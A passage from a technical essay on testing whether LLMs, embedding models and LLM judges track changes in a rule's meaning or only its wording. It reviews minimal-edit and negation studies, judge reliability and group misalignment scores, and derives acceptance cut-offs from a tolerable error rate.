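Two interpreters can agree on every familiar case but disagree when one detail changes. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short descriptions of conduct from earlier psychological studies. They altered the meaning of each by changing a few words, or sometimes only a single letter. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him".

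Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both, ten times each. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original versions | Correlation with people, reworded versions | Average change in rating after rewording |
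|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On the original versions, the models' ratings looked very similar to people's. On the reworded versions, the models' ratings often changed little. For the beard example, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. When "wrongfully" was changed to "rightfully", people's average fell to −1.35, but the model's was still 3.81.

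These models are several generations old, and newer ones may detect such changes more reliably. Some of the reworded cases were also strange, such as closing a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in, and people disagreed more about the reworded cases than about the originals. The design still carries over to R, so a set of cases should contain pairs that differ in one material detail, such as a box ticked by the customer and a box ticked in advance by the website. An interpreter that permits both has probably missed the difference, and a set containing only boxes ticked by customers would not reveal this.

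The study also shows why repeated runs of one model can't replace a group of people. For the rightfully convicted prisoners, the standard deviation was 2.93 for people's ratings and 0.07 for the ten ratings from GPT-4o-mini. Running a model ten times measures how consistent it is, but doesn't show how many ways the staff read the rule.

### Other comparisons and what they require

Verdicts on cases require nothing more than the chance to put questions to both interpreters. Other methods require more information and answer different questions.

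| Method | Requires | Can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Group misalignment score | everyone's position, how far the positions conflict, and how much each person cares | how divided a group is |
| Agreement in errors | verdicts and the correct answers | whether two interpreters make the same mistakes |
| Similarity of representations | internal activations, or brain scans for people | whether two systems group cases in similar ways |
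| Continuation probabilities | the probabilities a model gives to possible next words | how far two texts, or two models, differ in what they lead to |
| Success of joint tasks | a record of dealings between the two | whether two vocabularies work together in practice |

### Scoring a group

A company with hundreds of clerks and several AI systems may want one figure for all of them. The score in Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group have incompatible goals. If all the goals exclude each other, it is

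(sum over pairs of goals of 2 × number of members with one × number with the other) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the size of the group. The formula works equally well with readings of a rule in place of goals. If six of ten clerks accept ticked boxes and four don't, the score for that question is 2 × 6 × 4/(10 × 9), or 0.53.

Two readings rarely conflict in every case, so the full version weights each pair by a degree of conflict between 0 and 1. This weight can be the share of cases in which the two readings lead to different verdicts. That share was 20% in the hundred cases above, so the ten clerks would score 0.53 × 0.20, or about 0.11. This is the probability that two random clerks would decide a random case differently.

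Kierans and colleagues give (k − 1)/k as the score of a group evenly divided among k goals, which is 0.5 for two goals. That holds only for large groups, and two clerks who disagree score 1 instead of 0.5.

The model can also weight each pair by how much its members care about the subject, using √(w₁ × w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the two members' weights, each between 0 and 1. In an example with a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system, the score was 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, where the system encouraged impulse purchases. Kierans and colleagues chose the weights and degrees of conflict themselves, and they leave open how to learn an agent's goals.

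For a rule like R, the weights can make the score misleading. If the clerks who accept ticked boxes don't care about the question at all, their weight is 0 and the score falls to 0, even though they still send out the files.

### Shared errors

Once the company has decided what R requires in each case, it can check whether two interpreters make the same mistakes, which matters when one is supposed to catch the other's errors. The usual measure, error consistency, is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each verdict is right or wrong. Suppose two systems are each right on 80 of 100 cases. If they are wrong on the same 20, error consistency is 1, and a second opinion adds nothing. If they are never wrong on the same case, error consistency is (0.60 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or −0.25, and comparing their verdicts would reveal every error.

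Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, point out that two systems can be wrong about the same item in different ways. One may mistake a bear for a cat while the other mistakes it for a book. Their misclassification agreement is kappa calculated on the systems' answers to only the items both got wrong. It is uninformative when the only options are to permit or forbid, because two interpreters who are both wrong must have given the same answer, but it becomes informative when there is a third option, such as "ask a manager".

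Xu and colleagues also propose a measure that needs only the number of times each system mistook one category for another. It compares these error patterns using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The company could apply it to an old system whose individual decisions no longer exist.

In tests on distorted images, pairs of AI models tended to make the most similar errors, followed by pairs of people, then pairs of one person and one model. If the same holds for rules, a second AI system is a weaker check on an AI system than a person is. All these measures become unreliable when the interpreters are nearly perfect, because there are too few errors to compare.

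### Inside the models

Researchers with access to two systems' internal activations can compare how the systems represent the same cases. One common method, centred kernel alignment, in effect builds a table for each system showing which inputs produce similar activations, and measures how closely the two tables match. For example, one system might represent a ticked box much like a signed form, while the other represents it much like a spoken yes.

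Comparing internal representations could hint at a difference before it affects any decision, but it can't replace comparing verdicts. Two systems might arrange the cases identically and still draw the line between permitted and forbidden in different places. The data are also hard to get, because many companies can't see the activations of the AI systems they use, and they would need brain scans for the clerks.

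Measuring agreement in errors may be an easier substitute for comparing two interpreters' internal data. Xu and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure correlated strongly when they compared models on the same dataset. Their models classified images and videos, and they had no internal data for people, so it is unclear whether the result extends to people or to the interpretation of rules.

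Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the meaning of a text, for a given language model, is the set of probabilities the model assigns to its possible continuations. Two texts are close in meaning if they make the same continuations likely. The idea can be adapted to compare two models given the same rule, R. Both models receive R followed by "The customer ticked the box, so the clerk", and the comparison is between the probabilities they assign to "sent the file" and "refused". If these are 0.8 and 0.2 for one model and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other (invented numbers), the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.19 bits.

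The comparison requires access to the probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. When the continuations are free text, it measures differences in wording along with differences in meaning, since one model may favour "declined" where the other favours "refused". A model's prediction of what a clerk would do also isn't necessarily what the model itself would do.

### Learning from joint tasks

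Two agents can sometimes test their shared understanding by working together. In Atencia and Schorlemmer's *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*, software agents with different vocabularies guess which of their own terms matches an unfamiliar one. A travel agent's program, for example, may have to work out whether a customer's program is requesting a flight or a hotel. The programs raise their confidence in a match if the dialogue reaches an end point that both recognise, and drop the match if the dialogue repeatedly fails.

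This requires no definitions and no access to the other agent's internals, but it works only if misunderstandings make the dialogue fail. A wrong booking probably will, but a disagreement about R may not. If the company's system accepts a ticked box and the outside firm's system asks only for "confirmation of consent", the transfer will go through and both systems will record a success, even if the firm's system, if asked, would have required a signature.

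## Testing whether a measure follows meaning or wording

Any of these measures may follow wording instead of meaning, as most embedding models did in the negation tests by Nikiema and colleagues. The company should run its own test, because its rules, languages and models will differ from those in published tests. The test below needs only a few dozen sentences and works for any measure that compares texts.

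1. Compare each text with itself, several times. The result should always be the best score that the measure can give.
2. Collect paraphrases that change many words and no meaning.
3. Make minimal edits, which are small changes of wording that change the meaning.
4. Score every paraphrase and every edit against the reference, and count how often an edit comes out closer than a paraphrase. A tie counts as half.
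5. Repeat the test with longer texts, with the edit in different positions, in every language the company uses and, for an LLM judge, with reworded instructions.

Language models can write the paraphrases. *PTEB* (2025) generates new ones each time it tests an embedding model, and human raters in eight languages found them highly similar to the originals. Someone should still read them, because if a paraphrase leaves out a condition in the original, a good measure will detect the change in meaning and be wrongly marked down for it.

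The edits should cover several types. R contains no number and no "and", so the company needs other rules for some of them.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | only if the customer has agreed | even if the customer has not agreed |
| Dropped condition | has agreed in writing | has agreed |
| "And" or "or" | the customer has agreed and a manager has approved | the customer has agreed or a manager has approved |
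| Number | keep the form for 7 years | keep the form for 70 years |
| Name | send the form to the Leeds office | send the form to the London office |
| Obligation | staff must check the form | staff should check the form |

### The test on R

These scores are invented.

| Text compared with R | Cosine similarity | LLM judge (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| R itself | 1.00 | 100 |
| A, the paraphrase | 0.84 | 92 |
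| B, the negation | 0.95 | 20 |
| C, the dropped condition | 0.97 | 94 |

Both measures pass the self-comparison. Step 4 here compares A with B and A with C. The cosine gets both comparisons wrong, and the judge gets only A with C wrong. Over a full set of rules, the company should report the failure rate for each type of edit, as it does for the calibration set.

### Separating wording from meaning

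A weakness of step 4 is that it changes wording and meaning at the same time, since A shares few words with R, while B and C share nearly all of them. Frias (2026) argues in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that people naturally write test sets this way. Reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully means replacing most of the words. In Frias's texts, the natural reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and the full restatements shared about 6%.

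The remedy is to add a paraphrase that stays close to the reference in wording and a reversal that doesn't. The cosines below are again invented.

| | Few words changed | Many words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as R | "A customer's records may go to an outside firm only if the customer has consented in writing." (0.99) | A (0.84) |
| Contrary meaning | B (0.95) | "Staff can share anyone's files with other companies, whether or not there's a signature." (0.70) |

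Within each column, the text with the same meaning now scores higher, so the cosine carries some information about meaning. It still can't be used to accept or reject outputs, because no single cut-off works for both columns. A cut-off of 0.97 works in the left column but rejects A in the right, and a cut-off of 0.77 works in the right column but accepts B in the left.

Frias found much the same with nine encoder set-ups on two tasks. When the measure had to separate reversals of meaning in similar wording from paraphrases in different wording, the AUC (0.5 for guessing) was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and at most 0.04 in the rest. With the amount of shared wording held fixed, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The best cut-off for similar wording differed from the best cut-off for different wording by 0.11 to 0.56.

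The original step 4 shows how the measure would perform on the company's real outputs, which will include many distant paraphrases and close reversals. To judge whether an encoder is worth building on, the company needs the balanced version. Someone who ran only the original step might conclude that embeddings can't represent negation at all, and Frias thinks this is a plausible origin of that belief. The study has a single author and only ten pairs per cell for each task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

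### A check that caught nothing

Frias also audited a check in a working system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, the lowest of which scored 0.83. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and scored 0.96. No cut-off did much better than chance at separating the 56 altered rewrites from 15 faithful ones.

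The results by type of edit are less expected. The table gives the AUC on two sets of texts.

| Edit | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Negation was far from the worst case, so a test set made only by inserting "not" would have missed the most serious weaknesses. Frias also read the test suites of four software components that use similar checks. None contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions, so they could not have revealed the problem.

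### Seven judges and one altered sentence

Aksoy and colleagues ran a larger test on LLM judges, using GPT-4o and six newer models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4. A program took a sentence from the middle of an English Wikipedia article and altered it by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article. It then placed zero to nine sentences before the altered one and zero to nine after it, either from the same article or from an unrelated one. The judge compared the result with the unaltered version and gave a similarity score from 0 to 100.

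Seven judges, three edits, two kinds of context and 100 combinations of sentences before and after make 4,200 settings. Each judge scored at least 100 documents in every setting.

In both kinds of context, all seven judges on average gave negation the lowest scores, replaced names the next lowest and swaps of "and" and "or" the highest. But the judges differed widely in how they used the scale.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
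|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for a single sentence and its negation | 18 | 18 | 52 |
| Gap between "and"/"or" swaps and negation, in original context | 37 | 15 | 5 to 6 |

The instructions defined a score between 51 and 75 as substantial similarity, with similarities outweighing differences. Sol's average score for a sentence and its negation falls in that range, partly because the instructions call for higher scores when two sentences share subject matter, as a sentence and its negation always do.

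### Length, position and context

Scores rose with the length of the document for every judge. If each sentence counted equally, one altered sentence among k would give a score of

100 × (k − 1)/k,

which is 50 for two sentences and about 95 for 19. GPT-4o scored below this line at nearly every length, while Terra, Sol and Gemini scored above it at every length in the original context. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, Sol gave at least 90 to 99% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so for only 16%. If the company compared whole pages and accepted anything above 90, Sol could let through a page that replaces R with B, as long as the rest of the page was correct.

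The position of the edit mattered much less for most judges. Aksoy and colleagues compared the average scores for edits in the first and second halves of a document. In original context, the averages differed by about one point at most for five of the judges, but by up to 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Gemma, both of which gave lower scores to early edits. The difference could be larger between the first and last sentences, reaching 16.5 points for GPT-4o's scores on negations at some lengths.

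Surrounding the altered sentence with unrelated text raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and edit, by up to 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues had considered that related text might either lead a judge to dismiss the edit as a slip or make the edit stand out by contradicting it. The results fit the second explanation. For example, a sentence denying that O'Hare airport is busier than Midway clashes with an article that describes O'Hare as a hub, but not with an article about a film. B would therefore probably score lower on a page about consent than on a page of mixed notices, so the company should run its test on the kind of page it checks.

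Even a single judge's scores vary from one run to the next. Aksoy and colleagues scored some single-sentence pairs twice, with the same text and instructions. Depending on the judge, the two scores were identical for only 19% to 70% of pairs, and the average difference was 2.5 to 10.8 points. All the judges ran at their default settings, which include some randomness. An output that scores 91 against a cut-off of 90 might easily fail on a second run.

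### The scoring rubric

Aksoy and colleagues tried other instructions with one judge, Gemma, on the same documents. The original rubric divides the scale into four bands and describes each. Removing the bands raised the average score for negated documents from 81 to 91, halved the score gap between negation and "and"/"or" swaps, and nearly eliminated Gemma's tendency to score early negations lower. Using a rubric adapted from the 0-to-5 sentence-similarity scale instead lowered the average for negated documents to 64. Nearly half of them scored exactly 66, the top of the level for texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information.

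That level describes a negated document well enough. But Gemma also put 75% of the "and"/"or" swaps in the rubric's top level, which is for texts that mean the same thing. A judge may therefore misapply a rubric even when it describes each level precisely.

Bands can also make scores look more precise than they are. 78% of GPT-4o's scores for negated documents fell at the edges of the bands, at 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76. With such a judge, moving a cut-off from 60 to 70 would change almost no decisions, but moving it from 74 to 77 could reverse many.

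### Fact triples that fail the self-comparison

The fourth set of instructions was meant to make the score more objective. Gemma had to list the facts in each document as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Caesar; was; a Roman general). A program then calculated

score = 100 × (number of triples in both lists) / (number of different triples in either list).

A document compared with itself should always score 100. With the other three sets of instructions, identical documents did so more than 99% of the time. With triples, they averaged 58, and over a third scored below 50, even though the formula is exact and its other scores look plausible.

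The extraction step caused the failure, because Gemma often listed different triples when it was given the same text again. For the sentence "The half-built sloop was formally christened Stork on 25 May 1756", the subject of the triple containing the date was "the half-built sloop" in one pass and "Stork" in the other. The program required exact matches and gave the sentence a score of 33 against itself, which is the score when, for example, each list has two triples and only one matches. Longer documents have more triples that can differ, so identical documents averaged 71 if they had up to three sentences and 53 if they had 14 or more.

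This noise hid the effect of the edits. The average scores for the three types of edit were all between 47 and 51, and an altered document scored higher than an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time. Without the self-comparison, someone might have taken the average of 47 for negated documents as a sign that the method was strict.

Aksoy and colleagues mention possible remedies, such as reducing the model's randomness or accepting partial matches. A company that compares claims can also avoid much of the problem by extracting the reference's claims once, having a person check them, and then asking whether each output supports them. It then doesn't have to match them word for word against a second list of claims.

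### What the experiment leaves open

The negation edit always inserted the word "not", so the low scores don't prove that the judges understood the negated sentence. As Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge, a judge might simply treat any added negation as a major change. Two more sentences about R can help to distinguish the explanations:

- "A customer's records may not go to an outside firm if the customer has not agreed in writing" adds "not" twice and keeps the meaning.
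- "A customer's records may go to an outside firm even before the customer has agreed in writing" reverses the rule without any negative word.

A judge that scores the first below the second is probably reacting to the word.

The experiment used only documents from English Wikipedia, which contains few rules, and did not include dropped conditions, the edit that Fox and colleagues found hardest for judges. It also had no human scores, so the results show how the judges differ but not which judge's scale is right.

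### Rewording the judge's instructions

Two people at the company might ask a judge the same question in different words. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested how much this matters with 25 judges and 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw every item under two wordings and also saw the same wording again. The cost of rewording is

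(share of verdicts that match across wordings) − (share that match when the wording is repeated).

Subtracting the second share removes the judge's ordinary inconsistency, much like the correction for interpreters who contradict themselves.

| Task | Possible answers | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | yes or no | −0.057 |
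| Choose the better response | A or B | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −0.034 |

Llama 4 Scout gave the same coherence rating 97.4% of the time when the instructions were repeated and only 64.4% of the time when they were reworded. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its ratings so often under identical instructions that its small drop, from 63.0% to 62.8%, is weak evidence that rewording didn't affect it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from the averages any judge whose repeated verdicts matched less than 90% of the time on that task.

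Judges from the same developer may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could confirm a practically meaningful effect (more than 0.02) only for the coherence and accuracy tasks. None of the four tasks compares an output with a reference, so the figures might differ for restatements of R.

A company that rewrites its judge's instructions should run the whole test again. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check, and the results with Gemma's rubrics support this.

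### Numbers

Embeddings are particularly weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 finance questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%, and a model passed if the correct answer was closer to the question. Average accuracy across the models and 18 ways of writing the numbers was 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

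Notation made a large difference. The models averaged 62% on numbers like 0.8 and 50% on four-digit whole numbers, so a model that handles "8%" may not handle "0.08" or "3035".

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) suggests a reason. In 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value, so numbers that shared digits often scored as more similar than numbers of similar size. This would make "7 years" and "70 years" hard to tell apart. The company can train a model on numerical conditions, as *TabEmbed* (2026) does for data in tables, or handle the numbers with ordinary code.

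### Languages and longer passages

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends minimal edits to more than 275 languages. A program alters an English sentence, for example changing "The doctor believes the treatment works" to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". An embedding model passes if a translation of the original sentence is closer to the original than to the altered version. Other edits swap who did what to whom, replace a word with its opposite, or replace a specific word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird".

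The models were more accurate in languages that are common in training data. The rank correlation between a language's share of one large training collection and the models' average accuracy was 0.77 on one set of texts and 0.73 on another. Several of the models share a base model trained on that collection, but accuracy was also lower in languages that are less common on the web in general. If the company translates its handbook into a less common language, a good result on the English version is only weak evidence of a good result on the translation.

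Accuracy was also about 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although the program altered only one sentence in each paragraph. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) similarly found that negation changed embeddings less in longer texts.

Negation was the easiest of the four edits for the embedding models, but *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) describes an inserted "not" as the hardest of its five edits. The test by Michail and colleagues differs in that it compares two English sentences with a text in another language, so neither sentence gains much from sharing words with that text. The order of difficulty depends on the test as well as the model. Replacing a specific word with a general one was harder than negation for the embedding models, and C resembles that edit because it replaces written agreement with agreement of any kind.

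### Legislation, research papers and news

In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested five embedding models and four word-based measures on legislation, academic papers and news articles. For each document, they made versions with superficial changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, and versions with changes of meaning, such as negations and altered facts. A measure passed if it scored the superficially changed version as most similar to the original, a summary as next most similar, and the version with the changed meaning as least similar.

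The best measure, a simple count of character changes, passed in only 33.3% of cases. The best embedding model passed in 31.9%, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small in 1.1%.

The strict criterion partly explains these figures. A long bill with a few altered facts may well be closer to the original than a one-paragraph summary is, depending on how many facts changed and what the comparison is for. The company can avoid this problem by comparing edits only with paraphrases that keep all of the reference's content.

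### Training on negations and other edits

Researchers have tried to make measures more sensitive to negation by training them on it. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wrote a program that negates sentences and used its output to train NegBLEURT, a version of the text-generation measure BLEURT. NegBLEURT did far better than earlier measures on negated sentences without getting worse on other kinds of change.

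Later work takes similar approaches to embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model, and finds that variety in the examples matters more than their number. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds a component to an existing encoder. The paper's motivating example resembles R, A and B: a headline about polar bears and obesity, a paraphrase and a negation. Most general-purpose encoders failed to score the paraphrase higher than the negation.

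A good result after such training may only show that the model has learned the kinds of edits used in the test. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* uses the same five rules to make its training and test edits, and says so. A model trained on sentences with an inserted "not" could still miss "even before" or a change from "must" to "should".

Frias tested each of three quick repairs to the failed check on two sets of texts, the second from a separate writing session.

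| Repair | Score on first set | Score on second set |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Correcting the cosine for shared words | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Using an entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The first two rows give balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful rewrites accepted and the share of altered ones caught. The last row gives the AUC. A score of 0.5 is chance in every row. A company that had tested the word correction only on the first set would have used it with some confidence. The second set had only 40 rewrites, so the result for the entailment model is compatible with anything from worse than chance to moderately useful (0.36 to 0.71). Still, the company should have a different person write a second set of test sentences before it trusts any repair.

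### Shorter units and joint reading

Small edits have less effect in long texts, so comparing sentence by sentence or claim by claim should make them easier to detect. The studies of length support this only indirectly, because they compare short texts with long ones and don't test whether splitting long texts improves detection. Splitting can hide an exception elsewhere in the document, so the company should ask a judge about exceptions separately.

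Another fix is to have one model read both texts together instead of embedding each separately. On pairs with matched wording, *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) could detect whether two texts meant the same thing much better from a model's internal activations during a joint reading than from separate embeddings. Separate embeddings still did worse after training on 49,000 pairs. The method also produced a small model that needs little compute and corrected the matches made by a cosine-based FAQ system. The tests used only PAWS-style pairs with swapped words, so they don't show that joint reading detects a dropped condition.

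A model that reads both texts together can also get the answer wrong. In the same study, activations from Llama 3 and Mistral models distinguished the pairs with a score of 0.90, but the models' own answers scored only 0.61.

### Yes-or-no questions

Judges are generally more consistent when they answer yes or no than when they give a grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on responses with changed layout, wording or length, and on others rewritten to deserve a different verdict. The judges did well on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts and worse on student essays graded from 1 to 6. On the essays, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 40% of paraphrases the expected grade.

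Part of this difference arises because matching one of six grades exactly is harder than matching one of two verdicts. The judges' essay grades still correlated with the expected grades at 0.90 or higher. The samples were also small, usually ten items per test. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence task's five grades to two, and rewording the instructions still affected that task most. The vagueness of "coherence" therefore probably matters as well as the number of grades.

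The judge's question should therefore be specific as well as binary. The earlier questions about forbidden and allowed transfers give a judge less room for interpretation than "Is the output equivalent to the reference?" With a yes-or-no judge, step 4 becomes counting the paraphrases the judge wrongly rejects and the edits it wrongly accepts, listed by type of edit.

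## Setting the threshold from the tolerable risk

When the company accepts every restatement that a judge scores at 90 or above, it also accepts some wrong ones. Its risk tolerance is how many wrong restatements it is willing to accept and how serious they may be. This decision affects customers, fines and staff time, so it belongs to whoever is responsible for the consequences, such as the privacy officer or the board. The scores alone aren't enough to set the tolerance, but once it is set, an engineer can use it to derive the cut-off for a particular measure.

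A usable tolerance specifies the failure, the rate and the unit the rate refers to. An example is "Of the restatements that reach staff, at most one in a thousand may allow a transfer that R forbids." The unit matters because a small failure rate per step can become a large one over many steps. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, the agent completes 100 of them without a violation only 36.6% of the time.

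### Tolerances in official and company frameworks

Official frameworks mostly do not set a number for tolerable risk. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and does not prescribe a level. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), developers of the most advanced models are expected to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to allow a safety margin.

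Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compare two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm, while a capability threshold limits what a model can do. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. The company can treat its cut-off the same way. It cares about leaked files, but it can't observe the harm each restatement will cause, so it limits the semantic distance, which it can measure.

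Bhardwaj proposes a more detailed format for AI agents. A "contract" separates hard constraints, where one violation is a breach, from soft ones, which an agent may violate if it recovers in time. The tolerance then consists of three numbers:

- p, the minimum probability that the agent keeps the contract for a whole session;
- δ, the share of soft constraints that it may violate at any one step;
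- k, the number of steps it has to recover.

Recovery can make a large difference, but only for constraints such as tone. If the agent in the example repairs 95% of its violations in time, the probability that a session has no unrepaired violation is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. R has to be a hard constraint because the agent can't restore a lost file by apologizing.

Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses and says that 0.90 may be enough for agents that only advise. Even 0.99 allows a breach in one session out of a hundred, or ten a month for a company with 1,000 sessions a month.

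*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a scheme for financial institutions in which the head of the business line gives each agent an impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. Scores range from 1, for looking up information, to 10, for acting directly on a trading or credit system without human confirmation.

### A distance is only a proxy for harm

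The same wrong sentence can do very different amounts of damage. If B appears in a draft that a lawyer will read, it costs a few minutes. If it appears in the instructions of an agent that sends files, it could expose thousands of customers. A rough estimate of the harm per output is

share of bad outputs × false acceptance rate × probability that someone acts on the output × cost,

where a bad output is one that differs materially from its reference. With invented values of 5%, 3%, 20% and £10,000, the result is £3 per output. Only the false acceptance rate depends on the cut-off. The company could also lower the harm by having someone check consent before each transfer, which may be cheaper than a better measure.

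Scores that combine several things are even further from harm. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give default weights for a reliability index, Θ, where higher is better:

Θ = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × (1 − drift) + 0.20 × 1/(1 + E) + 0.20 × resilience under stress.

Here E is the number of violation events. If the other terms stay at their maximum, a single event lowers Θ from 1 to 0.90, whether the agent answered late or leaked a file. The documentation for AgentAssert, a software library for enforcing these contracts, gives 0.90 as the threshold for letting an agent work autonomously. The company should apply such a threshold only after checking separately for breaches of R.

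### Weighing the two errors

If the company can say how bad one error is compared with the other, the cut-off follows from a short calculation. Let p now be the probability that a particular output is bad, let a be the cost of a false acceptance and let r be the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the output costs p × a on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × r. Rejecting is cheaper when

p > r / (r + a).

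Suppose a false acceptance does 50 times as much harm as a false rejection, which only means writing the sentence again. The company should then reject an output if the probability that it is bad exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If a false acceptance does only 5 times as much harm, as it might for a practice quiz, the limit is 1/6, or about 17%.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the outputs given a 2% probability of being bad really are bad. A cosine of 0.98 or a judge's score of 98 doesn't mean that an output has a 2% chance of being bad. The simplest way to get calibrated probabilities is to group labelled outputs by score and count the bad ones in each group. Suppose we did this for 1,000 of the system's real outputs and got the following results.

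| Judge's score | Outputs | Bad outputs | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | 700 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 90 to 94 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 80 to 89 | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| below 80 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

For the staff handbook, with costs of 1 and 50, the cut-off should be 95. For the quiz it should be 80. The cut-offs differ only because the tolerance does, since the judge and the outputs are the same. The 3.3% is based on only five bad outputs, so the company should label more outputs with scores near the cut-off before relying on that figure.

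The shares also depend on how common bad outputs are. If someone planted errors until half the set was bad, every group would look worse than it is in practice. If planted errors get the same scores as natural ones, the company can correct for this using the odds, p/(1 − p). A group with 40% bad outputs has odds of 0.67. If only 5% of ordinary outputs are bad, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the group's odds fall to 0.67/19 = 0.035, or a probability of 3.4%.

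A person can also review the doubtful outputs. If a review costs 0.2 and always gives the right answer, the company should accept an output when 50p is below 0.2, reject it when 1 − p is below 0.2, and otherwise send it for review. This means accepting outputs when p is below 0.4%, rejecting them when p is above 80%, and reviewing the rest.

### Base rates

Many companies can't put a price on a false acceptance but can say what percentage of accepted outputs they will allow to be bad. This percentage differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the percentage of bad outputs that are accepted. Converting one into the other requires the base rate, the percentage of all outputs that are bad.

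Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs are bad, the false acceptance rate is 3% and the false rejection rate is 10%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 15 | 485 | 500 |
| Good outputs | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Total | 8,565 | 1,435 | 10,000 |

The measure accepts 8,565 outputs, of which 15 (about 0.18%) are bad, and rejects 1,435, of which 485 (about a third) are bad. It therefore catches 97% of the bad outputs, but staff who read the rejected outputs will find that most of them are good, and may be tempted to relax the cut-off for that reason alone.

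Both figures change with the base rate, even if the measure performs exactly as before.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Bad among accepted outputs | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.18% | 34% |
| 20% | 0.83% | 71% |

The company tolerates one bad restatement in a thousand, or 0.1%, so a false acceptance rate of 3% is too high when 5% of outputs are bad. With 8,550 good outputs passing, at most about 8.6 bad ones can pass, which is 1.7% of the 500 bad outputs. The company might choose a ceiling of 1% to leave a margin. With that ceiling and the same false rejection rate, it would stay within its tolerance until about 8% of outputs were bad.

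### Showing that a rate is below the ceiling

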